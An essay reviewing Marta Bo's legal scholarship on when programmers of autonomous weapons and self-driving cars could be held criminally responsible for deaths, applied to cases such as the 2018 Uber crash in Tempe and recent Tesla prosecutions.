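# Marta Bo on the criminal responsibility of programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars

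## Marta Bo's question and the criminal law behind it

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both can kill people nobody meant to kill, and when that happens investigators tend to look first at the user. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors dropped their investigation of the company and later charged the safety driver. The programmers usually face no charge, although they decided much of what the machine would do long before anyone switched it on. Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, asks under what conditions they could be charged.

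Bo is a senior researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague and an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Her Asser Institute profile, *Dr Marta Bo LL.M*, lists a doctorate on human rights violations in the arrest and prosecution of pirates, and work at the International Criminal Court and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In July 2022 she completed four years of postdoctoral research in Geneva on autonomous weapons and war crimes, according to her SIPRI profile, *Dr Marta Bo*.

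Bo's main writings on the subject begin with a December 2020 blog post on human control over weapons and a 2021 article on the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians. In 2022 she published a SIPRI report with Bruun and Boulanin on state and individual responsibility, and in 2023 an article on people who fail to stop a weapon's attack. Her argument about programmers first circulated in July 2022 as a working paper, *Are Programmers In or 'Out of' Control?*, and was published as a book chapter in October 2024. In 2025 she turned to software that advises human officers on targets, in Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, and to biased military software, in Bruun and Bo's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*.

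### The thesis and its limits

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Bo argues that a programmer's control over a machine begins at the first stage of development and continues while others use the machine. This control covers both the machine's behaviour and the resulting harm. In principle, a programmer can therefore be criminally responsible for a death, provided that the programmer was able to understand and foresee the risk that came about, and that the risk fell within their functional obligations, meaning the duties of their job in the project.

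Bo connects her question to meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough understanding of and influence over an autonomous system to answer for what it does. Diplomats and campaigners mostly apply the phrase to the soldiers who deploy weapons. Bo wants to define it in terms of criminal law, so that it helps a court trace a crime to a particular person, including one who worked on the system years before. She concludes cautiously, describing how programmers "might be in control" of certain risks and leaving the rest to case-by-case analysis.

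Bo also limits her question to crimes that people commit with a machine. In her view, a machine cannot itself commit a crime, because software is capable of neither the conduct nor the state of mind that criminal law requires. Some scholars propose holding autonomous weapons themselves criminally liable, and the special law journal issue that she edited with the Geneva professor Paola Gaeta includes an article on whether that is possible or desirable.

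In the chapter, Bo considers the programmer only as a direct perpetrator, who commits the crime personally, or as a co-perpetrator, who commits it jointly with others. She leaves complicity, meaning help given to somebody else's crime, for separate treatment. German law bases co-perpetration on control over whether and how the offence takes place, which suits her control-based theory. She notes that American law has no similar category, so under American rules the programmer must satisfy every element of the offence alone. A programmer who does not meet this demanding test might still be an accomplice.

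Bo concentrates on the outward part of the crime and adds only some remarks on the mental part. She defines a programmer as a person who writes programs that instruct computers, and concedes that the term is a simplification. Developers, data labellers, component makers and manufacturers all contribute to a car or a weapon. According to a notice by the Asser Institute (2022) about the working paper, roughly 170 people worked on autonomous driving at Google at one point. The simplification weakens her analysis, because the second of her two conditions depends on who had which duty, and a model with one programmer cannot show how a court would find that out.

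In the same notice, Bo calls criminal responsibility a last resort and warns that too much of it could hold back technology that might reduce deaths on the road and in war. Civil liability, product liability, the responsibility of states and, in some countries, the criminal liability of companies may often be better remedies.

### The terms of criminal law

A conviction normally requires both an actus reus and a mens rea. The actus reus is the forbidden conduct, together with any result it must cause. The mens rea is the mental element, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If a motorist runs over and kills a cyclist, whether the motorist committed a crime depends on what he or she meant, knew or ought to have noticed.

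If a crime requires a result, such as a death, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. Courts ask whether the death would have occurred without that conduct, and then usually look for a closer connection, since any event depends on the acts of many people. Causation is hard to prove against a programmer because the death happens months or years after the code is written, in another place, and after users, data suppliers and bystanders have also acted.

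Lawyers distinguish conduct crimes from result crimes. A conduct crime is complete when somebody does the forbidden act. For example, a witness who lies under oath commits perjury even if nobody believes the lie. A result crime also requires a consequence; homicide, the standard example, requires a death. The legal theorist George Fletcher, whom Bo cites, says that the act and the harm are immediately connected in a conduct crime, while a result crime has a gap between them.

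Bo argues that the difference between conduct crimes and result crimes stops mattering once a machine, rather than the programmer, carries out the act. Even when the law requires no death, the programmer's work is still separate from the attack that the weapon carries out. So she asks much the same causal question about both kinds of crime, which is whether the programmer controlled the machine's behaviour, for a conduct crime, or its effects, for a result crime.

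This step is open to challenge, because a conduct crime punishes a person for doing something, and causing a machine to do it may not count as doing it. If the law forbids directing an attack, a prosecutor who proves that faulty code led a drone to attack must still explain why the programmer directed the attack, rather than the officer who launched the drone. Bo has some support, in a footnote, from the German scholar Albin Eser, whose reading of the International Criminal Court's statute could make an attack count as a result. If he is right, writing the code is the conduct and the attack is the result, so Bo is asking the correct question. Her argument needs another premise if that reading is wrong.

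This literature also uses the term "responsibility gap" for a situation in which a serious harm occurs and no person can be held responsible for it. In their *Introduction* to the special issue, Gaeta and Bo explain that autonomous weapons might produce such a gap because a system that learns may interact with its surroundings in ways that neither its developer nor its user can foresee. Users who could not foresee an attack are hard to convict, which makes programmers the obvious next candidates. But since developers may be unable to foresee the attack either, holding the programmer responsible closes the gap only in cases where the programmer could have known something that the user could not.

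### Two machines and the offences that fit them

Bo treats cars and weapons together because both depend on object recognition, the software's ability to identify what its sensors detect. A car that mistakes a lorry for bright sky and a drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter fail at a similar task, and both may kill without anyone having intended it. Pairing them also lets Bo draw on national courts' long experience with causation in homicide to develop international criminal law's rudimentary theory of causation.

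Autonomous weapons and self-driving cars still differ considerably. Engineers build weapons to kill and cars to carry people, so a death caused by a car is an accident, while killing the right person is a weapon's purpose. Armies also use weapons against an adversary who will try to deceive or disable them. The law is stricter on the car industry, because negligently causing a death on the road can be a crime, whereas Bo accepts that a programmer's negligence cannot make anyone guilty of a war crime.

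For cars, her American example is the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the institute approved in 1962. The code is not itself law anywhere, but according to its foreword it influenced, at least in part, thirty-four state codes, including Arizona's. Under section 210.1, a person who purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently causes another's death is guilty of criminal homicide. Section 210.3 makes it manslaughter if the person acted recklessly, that is, consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk. Bo's chapter mistakenly cites section 2.13(1)(b), which concerns entrapment, for manslaughter. Section 210.4 makes it negligent homicide if the person was unaware of such a risk but should have perceived it. The ordinary maximum sentences are ten years for manslaughter and five for negligent homicide.

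Bo sets aside traffic offences and vehicular homicide, which some legislatures have made a separate crime. This omission matters little under the Code, because its drafters designed section 210.4 mainly to replace vehicular homicide statutes.

Bo's civil-law example is Germany. Under section 212 of its criminal code, in the English translation that juris publishes, killing a person without the aggravating features of murder, such as greed or cruelty, carries at least five years in prison. Under section 222, causing a death by negligence carries up to five years or a fine. Bo calls the section 212 offence manslaughter, but it differs from the American crime of the same name. The American crime is reckless killing, while the German one is intentional killing, although German law treats willingly taking the risk of a death as enough. A programmer who foresaw that a braking fault might kill and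 accepted that risk would therefore face a minimum of five years, while a colleague who carelessly overlooked the same fault would face a maximum of five.

All four are result crimes. Bo thinks their wording does not exclude programmers, because a badly designed algorithm could conceivably cause a fatal crash. The dispute is then about how strong the causal link has to be.

For weapons, Bo turns to the war crime of attacking civilians, which two treaties define differently. Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers the crime in international armed conflicts, and article 8(2)(e)(i) covers it in civil wars. The elements in Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(i) Attacking civilians* require that the perpetrator directed an attack, that civilians were its object and that the perpetrator intended them to be. Because the elements do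 not include a death, she classes the offence as a conduct crime. Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires that the attack cause death or serious injury to body or health, which makes the offence a result crime. If somebody deliberately fires a missile at a crowded market and it fails to explode, the outward elements may be complete under the Rome Statute but are not under the Protocol.

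Judges have not always distinguished crimes that are complete once an attack is launched from crimes that require harm. A Case Matrix Network digest of case law quotes one ruling that the Rome Statute crime is committed when the attack is launched, and an older ruling that a prohibited attack must have caused deaths, serious injuries or extensive damage.

Bo thinks an autonomous weapon is most likely to fail by not telling civilians from soldiers. She is therefore mainly concerned with indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so Bo relies on international courts that have treated such attacks as a form of attacking civilians. She adds that programmers may bear more responsibility if a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could aim it at a specific military target,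 however carefully they used it. This is sensible because the fault then lies in the design.

A war crime must also take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but most programmers work in offices in peacetime. Bo replies that some of them write or update software during a war, and for those the requirement is no great obstacle. As for the rest, she holds that their control lasts from the programming until the weapon attacks. This second reply depends on the thesis that the chapter is trying to establish. It is also hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute's further requirement that the perpetrator was aware of the circumstances that made the situation an armed conflict. Someone who finished the code before the war began, and never touched it again, could hardly have been aware of them.

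### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Bo's example of a weapon that may already have acted autonomously is the Kargu-2, an attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The allegation comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored violations of the arms embargo on the country. Paragraphs 63 and 64 of its report describe a 2020 offensive by the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data connection to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

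This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The "or" leaves unclear which machines struck which convoys, and the sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do but doesn't identify a time when one did it. According to KPBS (2021), people can also operate the Kargu-2 manually. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not specify whether the drone had killed anyone, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the manufacturer's denial.

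Even if the drone did choose its own targets, the two paragraphs do not describe a war crime of the kind Bo discusses. Military convoys and retreating soldiers are ordinarily lawful targets, and the panel mentions no attack on civilians by the Kargu-2. The episode is more useful as an example of how decisions are divided between operators and developers. An operator with no connection to a drone in flight can choose when and where to launch it but cannot correct it afterwards. Any distinction the drone then makes between a soldier and a civilian depends on work its developers did beforehand.

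## Which failures are in the programmer's control

Bo sorts the possible failures of a car or weapon by source and applies her two conditions, foreseeability and functional obligations, to each. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* she calls this classification preliminary, because a court would still have to find causation and fault. But if a failure was outside the programmer's control, her theory gives no grounds for convicting the programmer of the resulting death.

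| Source of failure | Self-driving car | Autonomous weapon | In the programmer's control? | Bo's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm design | The software misses an object or wrongly predicts a movement | The software misidentifies a target or fails to recognise a surrender | In principle, yes | Programmers decide how the system classifies and predicts |
| Training data and labels | Annotators label pictures wrongly, or the system learns something unexpected on the road | Data are missing, poor or unlike the battlefield; smoke and camouflage hinder their collection | Labels: arguably no. Learning in use: it depends | Other people often label the data, and the programmer may be unable to foresee the error |
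| The user | The driver does not take over in time | Programmers and officers share decisions | Car: mostly no. Weapon: sometimes | Interface design is arguably not the programmer's job, but a weapon's programmer may help to prepare an attack |
| Communication links | A link fails, or another car sends wrong data | The link to the operator or to other weapons fails | No | The failure lies beyond any single programmer's duties |
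| Hacking and interference | Stickers on road signs cause the car to ignore a speed limit | The enemy jams signals, feeds in false data or disguises a target | It depends | The programmer may have been able to foresee the attack and guard against it |
| Bystanders and adversaries | A pedestrian slips and falls in front of the car | The enemy changes its tactics, which causes "data drift" | Usually no | Nobody could foresee the behaviour |

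Bo gives two answers about signal jamming. She first lists it among enemy attacks, for which a programmer's responsibility depends on whether the attack could have been foreseen and prevented. She later lists it among the causes of communication failures that could not be attributed to a programmer. The first answer is better. Armies have jammed each other's radio signals for about a century, so anyone who writes software for a drone knows that the drone may lose its radio link, and can decide in advance whether it should turn back or continue attacking if that happens.

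Data drift, in which conditions change until they no longer resemble the data used to train a system, raises a similar difficulty. For instance, fighters might start travelling in civilian lorries. Bo thinks such changes are hard to foresee and therefore not the programmer's responsibility. But anyone who programs weapons knows that the enemy will try some trick, even if they could not predict which one. Whether the risk was foreseeable therefore depends on how narrowly a court describes it.

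The same is true of the pedestrian who slips in front of a car that is obeying every traffic rule. The fall was a surprise, although people do sometimes fall in the road. Bo recognises this problem and says we still need to determine which unusual behaviour programmers should foresee, and whether the standard should be higher when the victims are human. She does not raise these questions about the battlefield, where surprises are much more common.

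### Turning rules into code

Bo is most willing to hold programmers responsible for failures in algorithm design. Driving software has to identify objects, interpret situations and predict what people will do next. It should, for example, distinguish an ordinary pedestrian from a police officer directing traffic. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, allegedly because the car's sensors failed to distinguish a white lorry crossing the road from the bright spring sky. Bo thinks the programmer could be criminally responsible if an error like this results from inadequate algorithm design.

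Part of the design work is translating law into instructions for a machine. A speed limit is easy to translate because software can compare two numbers, but a duty to drive carefully is much harder. Somebody has to decide what careful driving means in terms a computer can measure, such as how much distance to leave behind a cyclist in the rain, and that decision is partly a legal judgement. Bo therefore asks whether programmers make these decisions alone or with lawyers and manufacturers.

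Newer legislation has not removed the vagueness. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*), but somebody still has to turn that standard into tests that software can pass or fail.

Precise rules, such as traffic laws, cause trouble too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in late 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. If software learns to drive from recorded examples, nobody may have written the relevant rule into the code. The developers then mainly decide which examples to use and which behaviour to reward, so a design failure is difficult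 to separate from a data failure.

Navigating is much easier for an armed drone than deciding when to release a weapon, because in flight the drone mostly has to avoid obstacles. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and never to target civilians. Many fighters wear no uniform, so the software may have to predict from a person's behaviour whether he is a lawful target, or whether he is surrendering.

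Most programmers have some knowledge of traffic rules, but few know the law of war, so Bo expects weapons programmers to need close help from military lawyers and operators. This help divides the responsibility. If a lawyer wrongly specifies that anyone carrying a rifle is a target, and a programmer codes the instruction faithfully, the mistake falls more naturally under the lawyer's duties than the programmer's.

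Weapons programmers may also stay involved for longer. Bo thinks they may have to update the system or change its target parameters shortly before an operation, or during it. A programmer who does this may know the location, the intended targets and perhaps which civilians are nearby. The question is then what the programmer could foresee about that attack rather than about the weapon in general, and a prosecutor should find that question easier to answer.

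### Training data

Bo is much less willing to blame programmers for bad data. In supervised learning, annotators label examples, marking one picture as a stop sign and another as a cyclist, and the training process adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. Bo says that if an annotator's wrong label leads to a crash, the programmer arguably could not have foreseen it. For weapons, she says such a mistake might be attributable to someone, but not to the programmers.

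Bo treats deep learning separately, as a form of unsupervised learning, and asks whether the programmer could have foreseen the particular risk. Classifying it this way is a technical mistake, because deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers, often on labelled data. The mistake affects her argument if, for example, a deep network misses a white lorry because annotators left white lorries unmarked. Her treatment of labels would excuse the programmer, while her treatment of deep learning would require asking what the programmer could have foreseen. Asking about foreseeability is the better approach in both cases.

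Bo accepts that programmers might eventually know enough about data failures to owe due diligence, a duty to take reasonable care over the data, but she openly assumes that they "have not reached that stage yet". This assumption was already doubtful when she wrote. She takes her list of enemy attacks from Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on data problems in military systems, and she notes that anticipating such problems is central to that report. Engineers also expect some labels to be wrong, so they check samples of them.

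The assumption is even weaker in 2026. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) traces three kinds of bias (those already present in society, those introduced by technical choices, and those that emerge in use) through four stages of a system's life. Participants from Palantir and OpenAI attended a SIPRI workshop on bias in military AI in February 2025.

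Carmakers have also had a more specific warning. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation into 3.2 million Teslas over concerns that the system "may fail to detect or warn drivers in poor visibility". An investigation does not establish a defect, and a programmer cannot learn from a general warning which label is wrong. Even so, Tesla's developers could hardly argue now that a failure of this kind was unforeseeable.

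Bo's own later work also counts against the assumption. In their 2025 article on bias in military AI, Bruun and Bo describe how software can mistake harmless people for threats. If developers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, the system may pick out migrant workers who use them. Software that estimates how many civilians are near a target may also miss people in wheelchairs if the training data include few of them. These errors are predictable results of choices about data and assumptions.

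Bruun and Bo add that developers need to consider where a system will operate when they collect and process its data. They think that removing every bias is nearly impossible, but that the law of war may require reducing the risk. Collecting more information about a local population can make the data more representative, but it may also mean putting those people under more surveillance.

None of this makes a programmer criminally responsible. The law of war places these obligations on the parties to a conflict, and Bruun and Bo leave open what it requires during development. A programmer who neglected the data might only have been careless, which Bo says is not enough for a war crime. But on the question of control, the 2025 article does not fit well with her earlier treatment of data. It would be better to ask who chose the data, who checked them and what those people knew. A programmer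 would usually have no control over an annotator's isolated mistake, but would have control over a known gap in the data, at least if the programmer's job included choosing or testing them.

### Drivers, interfaces and contracts

Bo doubts that users can always do what manufacturers expect of them. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to pay less attention and rely on it too much, a problem known as automation bias. A driver who has watched a car handle a hundred junctions correctly may be slow to brake if it fails at the next one. Poor interface design makes this worse, for example if the signal to take over is faint or comes too late. Bo thinks the driver could then escape criminal responsibility.

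Bo adds that interfaces arguably fall outside the programmer's functional obligations, and so outside the programmer's control. This is too broad, because someone programmed when the warning sounds. The engineer who worked on object recognition may have had no say in that, but Bo's own focus on each person's duties suggests that the engineer who coded the warning should answer for it.

Users can also influence a machine before it sets off. Bo discusses "ethics settings", which would determine in advance how a car acts when it cannot avoid hurting someone. Manufacturers could fix these settings or let owners choose them. Some scholars propose similar settings for weapons, partly to make it clearer how responsibility is divided between makers and users, although Bo notes the idea is controversial. An owner or officer who chose the setting would find it harder to blame the programmer for the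 choice.

Bo observes that manufacturers also often put responsibility clauses in their contracts with customers, though practice varies. Such a clause may decide who pays for an accident, but it does not bind a prosecutor. It could, however, be evidence that the driver knew about the duty to watch the road. Tesla has said its systems require "fully attentive" drivers, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

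That instruction helps only to the extent that drivers can follow it, and a designer who knows about automation bias knows that many will not. Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer and engineer quoted in Streetsblog SF's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020), thought that both sides had made this kind of mistake before the Tempe crash, the driver by assuming that the software would be vigilant and its designers by assuming that the driver would be.

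### Whom prosecutors have charged

Prosecutors have mostly charged drivers. In Gardena, California, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and hit another car, killing two people. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appears to have been the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system, according to AP's *Felony charges are 1st in a fatal crash involving Autopilot*. The Los Angeles Times' *A Tesla on autopilot killed two people in Gardena* (2022) reported that the victims' families sued both the driver and Tesla. NHTSA responded to questions about the charges by saying that no vehicle on sale could drive itself and that all state laws hold human drivers responsible, according to Fortune (2022).

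In a more recent case, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, a suburb of Houston, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. In early July the driver was facing a manslaughter charge. He had told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, a Tesla system that still requires supervision, and that he had "passed out". Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs.

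The vehicle's data contradict part of this account. In its preliminary findings, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board reports that the driver had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a limit of 30. According to court documents described in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he did not brake, the system had worked without problems on earlier deliveries, and he had searched online for "Tesla FSD too timid".

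Under Bo's classification, this evidence points to the user. But the data record only the pedal's position, not whether the man pressing it was conscious, and the safety board had not yet determined the probable cause in its July findings. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* also warns that the word "overridden" may mislead. In an earlier Tesla crash, the subject of the Benavides lawsuit, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. The commentary leaves open whether Full Self-Driving works the same way. If it does, investigators would have reason to ask why emergency braking did not stop the car, which is a question about design.

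In the Benavides case, a jury found Tesla civilly liable even though the driver had his foot on the accelerator. The jury could do this without anyone identifying a guilty programmer. The driver received a $1,000 fine and settled a separate civil claim. The family in Texas has also sued Tesla, alleging gross negligence and a failure to warn of defects.

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged a developer over any of these deaths or the one in Tempe. There also seems to be no well-known prosecution of a developer in another country over a fatal self-driving crash, although a local case could easily go unnoticed abroad. Bo's theory is therefore still untested in court, but the lack of prosecutions does not refute it, since a driver is much easier to identify and investigate than one member of a large development team.

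### What newer road laws change

The American prosecutions rest on laws that treat the person behind the wheel as the driver. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes this for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, this person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. This would not protect a driver using a system like the one in the Texas car, which requires constant supervision.

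According to the law firm SHMA, each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives. This responsibility is mainly regulatory. Another law firm, Ashfords, lists compliance notices, redress notices and fines among the civil sanctions, and says that criminal liability is possible where false safety information leads to death or serious injury. A company that hides a braking fault could therefore be prosecuted, but writing the faulty code is not in itself one of these offences. The Act's protection for users was not in force when the Act passed, and Maílis Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

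France legislated earlier, and the French Ministry of Ecology's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021) summarises liability rules that were to take effect by September 2022. The French Automobile Club explains that drivers can avoid criminal liability while an automated system controls the car in accordance with its conditions of use. During that time, article L. 123-2 of the highway code makes the manufacturer criminally responsible for unintentional deaths and injuries if a prosecutor proves fault.

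The French rule goes further than the British one, because it applies ordinary offences of unintentional killing and injury to the maker. But the maker will almost always be a company, so a court could convict it without deciding which programmer was at fault. The International Criminal Court has no such alternative for war crimes, because it can try only individuals.

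## How the causal link is drawn from code to harm

Even if a failure lay within a programmer's control, the prosecution must prove that the programmer's work caused the death. This is difficult because a long time passes between the work and the death, and many other people act in between.

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo quotes the view that the conditions for causation are "ultimately a matter of legal policy". She then favours the theories that best help to suppress crimes committed with cars and weapons. A defence lawyer would object that a court should establish who caused a death before considering whom to punish. Bo's approach is easier to defend if her preferred theories can also lead to acquittals, and the best way to check is to apply them to a real case.

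### The Tempe crash second by second

Bo begins her chapter with the 2018 crash in Tempe but never applies the causal tests to it. The crash is well suited to those tests because investigators recovered the software's data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, at a place without a crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

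| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then predicted travel along the next lane |
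| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a moving person as a stationary object. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for anyone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, so the NTSB slightly overstated the problem when it said the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The decision to discard earlier positions may have mattered more than any missing rule about jaywalkers.

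Uber had also restricted the braking. It added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, but only if this would prevent the collision rather than just soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car using this system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

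Six seconds before the impact, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, began looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, with the car at 39 mph. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The board does not assign legal blame, so its ranking of these causes does not decide who caused the death in criminal law.

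In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, acting in place of the local prosecutor, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, a decision that covered the corporation but not its individual engineers. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which Bo calls "negligent manslaughter". Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. No court therefore had to decide whether the software, or anyone who wrote it, had caused Herzberg's death.

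### But-for causation and proximate cause

Bo starts with but-for causation. Under section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, conduct can be a cause only if the result would not have occurred without it. This test works well when someone fires a gun at another person's chest.

It also works fairly well for Uber's software as a whole. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible, because 3.9 seconds before the impact the car was about 74 metres away, and even within Uber's braking limits it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres. But the revised software contained many changes, so the comparison does not show which engineer's decision made the difference.

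The but-for test also includes too many people. Herzberg might have lived if she had crossed elsewhere, if Vasquez had watched the road, or if Uber had not cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one a few months earlier. And the test can exclude people it should include. If either of two faults alone would have led to the crash, whoever introduced one can say that the other would have killed Herzberg anyway.

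Courts therefore also look for a proximate cause, which in Bo's account means that the result was foreseeable. The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and if it was foreseeable, it need not break the causal link between the software and the death. Pedestrians crossing between crosswalks are even easier to foresee. However, the managers who decided how to supervise the test cars could foresee all this at least as well as the engineers could, so proximate cause does little to distinguish the two groups.

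Bo says that the Model Penal Code adopts the proximate cause test, although section 2.03 does not use the term. Bo separately discusses the Code's own rule for reckless and negligent crimes under the name "harm within the risk".

### Tests that look at the risk

German adequacy theory resembles proximate cause. A condition counts as a cause if experience shows that conditions of that type generally produce that kind of effect. This excludes freak accidents, but Bo points out that criminal law does not apply the theory in its pure form, and that the theory leaves open whose knowledge matters. For example, an outside observer would know that people cross roads in many places, but only someone familiar with Uber's software would know that it did not retain pedestrians' earlier positions.

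Experience could even help the defence. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents Uber recorded in autonomous mode across its test sites involved a car hitting a pedestrian. A prosecutor would reply that the relevant experience is that of engineers who track moving objects, and that they could expect trouble from a system that discards its record of an object's movement each time it relabels the object.

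The harm-within-the-risk test fits software better. Under section 2.03(3) of the Model Penal Code, the result must in principle fall within the risk that the defendant knew about or, for negligence, should have known about. The engineer who decided to discard earlier positions should have known that the car might misjudge where a moving person was going, and Herzberg's death falls within that risk. The engineer who wrote the one-second pause was worried about the opposite danger, needless braking. But a pause obviously also delays necessary braking, and Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for the delay.

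Unlike but-for and proximate cause, this approach lets a court examine one decision at a time. It also makes causation overlap with fault, because the prosecution would use much the same evidence to prove that a death fell within a risk and that the engineer should have noticed that risk.

Under some German theories, the causal link instead depends on whether the defendant created or increased an unlawful risk, and whether the violated rule was meant to prevent the harm that followed. The NTSB found that turning off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber could answer that Volvo's braking was incompatible with its own system, but engineers could evidently solve that problem, since after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving.

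The same German theories contain a possible defence, which Bo mentions only in a footnote. A court may refuse to attribute a death to the defendant if the victim or a third person voluntarily took a risk after the defendant acted. Herzberg crossed in front of an approaching car where there was no crosswalk, and Vasquez looked away from the road. A programmer's lawyer would raise both facts, and Bo should have discussed whether a person lulled by the machine took that risk voluntarily.

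Bo ends her survey of national law with the teleological theory, which she takes from a 1958 article by Paul Ryu. When something intervenes between the defendant's act and the harm, a court asks whether the act contributed to the intervening event or chance produced it. The software had nothing to do with Herzberg's decision to cross, but it arguably contributed to Vasquez's inattention, because software that drives well most of the time encourages its supervisor to relax. Taken literally, this would make a programmer more responsible for a driver's inattention the better the software usually performed, so the theory needs some further limit.

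### The duties of the job

Bo limits causation with an approach that Marjolein Cupido discusses in a 2021 article on causation in international crimes, an area where the theory of causation is less developed than in national law. The approach looks at a person's function and area of operation, and restricts causation to dangers that the person "creates through his activity and has the power to avoid". It fits software companies because many people contribute to the product, and most of them have no control over most of it.

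Bo combines this approach with theories that rely on foreseeability to reach two conditions, foreseeability and functional obligations. A risk that meets both is in principle causally imputable to the programmer, meaning that a court may treat the harm as the programmer's doing. The engineer responsible for tracking pedestrians in Tempe might meet both conditions, but an engineer who worked on the maps would not, even if a colleague had mentioned the tracking problem to them.

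She then uses the same two conditions to define meaningful human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that control requires traceability, meaning that at least one person involved in designing or using a system must be able to understand its possible effects. Bo reads this as requiring that the risks be foreseeable. This changes the condition substantially, because the philosophers require only that somebody understand the system, whereas a criminal court must find that the particular defendant could have foreseen the particular risk. Each defendant might therefore be able to show that only someone else understood the system.

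Their account has another condition, "tracking", which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. Bo leaves this condition out, though it would have been useful for analysing the Tempe crash. The software there failed to respond to the pedestrian crossing the road, even though several people at Uber may have understood its limitations.

Bo does not explain who fixes the functional obligations. If the employer does, a badly run company may protect its staff by never assigning anyone the relevant duty. Fortune noted that Uber's self-driving unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. It would be odd if those gaps made its engineers harder to convict. A court could instead ask what a competent engineer doing the same work would have regarded as part of the job, but that would be close to an ordinary negligence standard.

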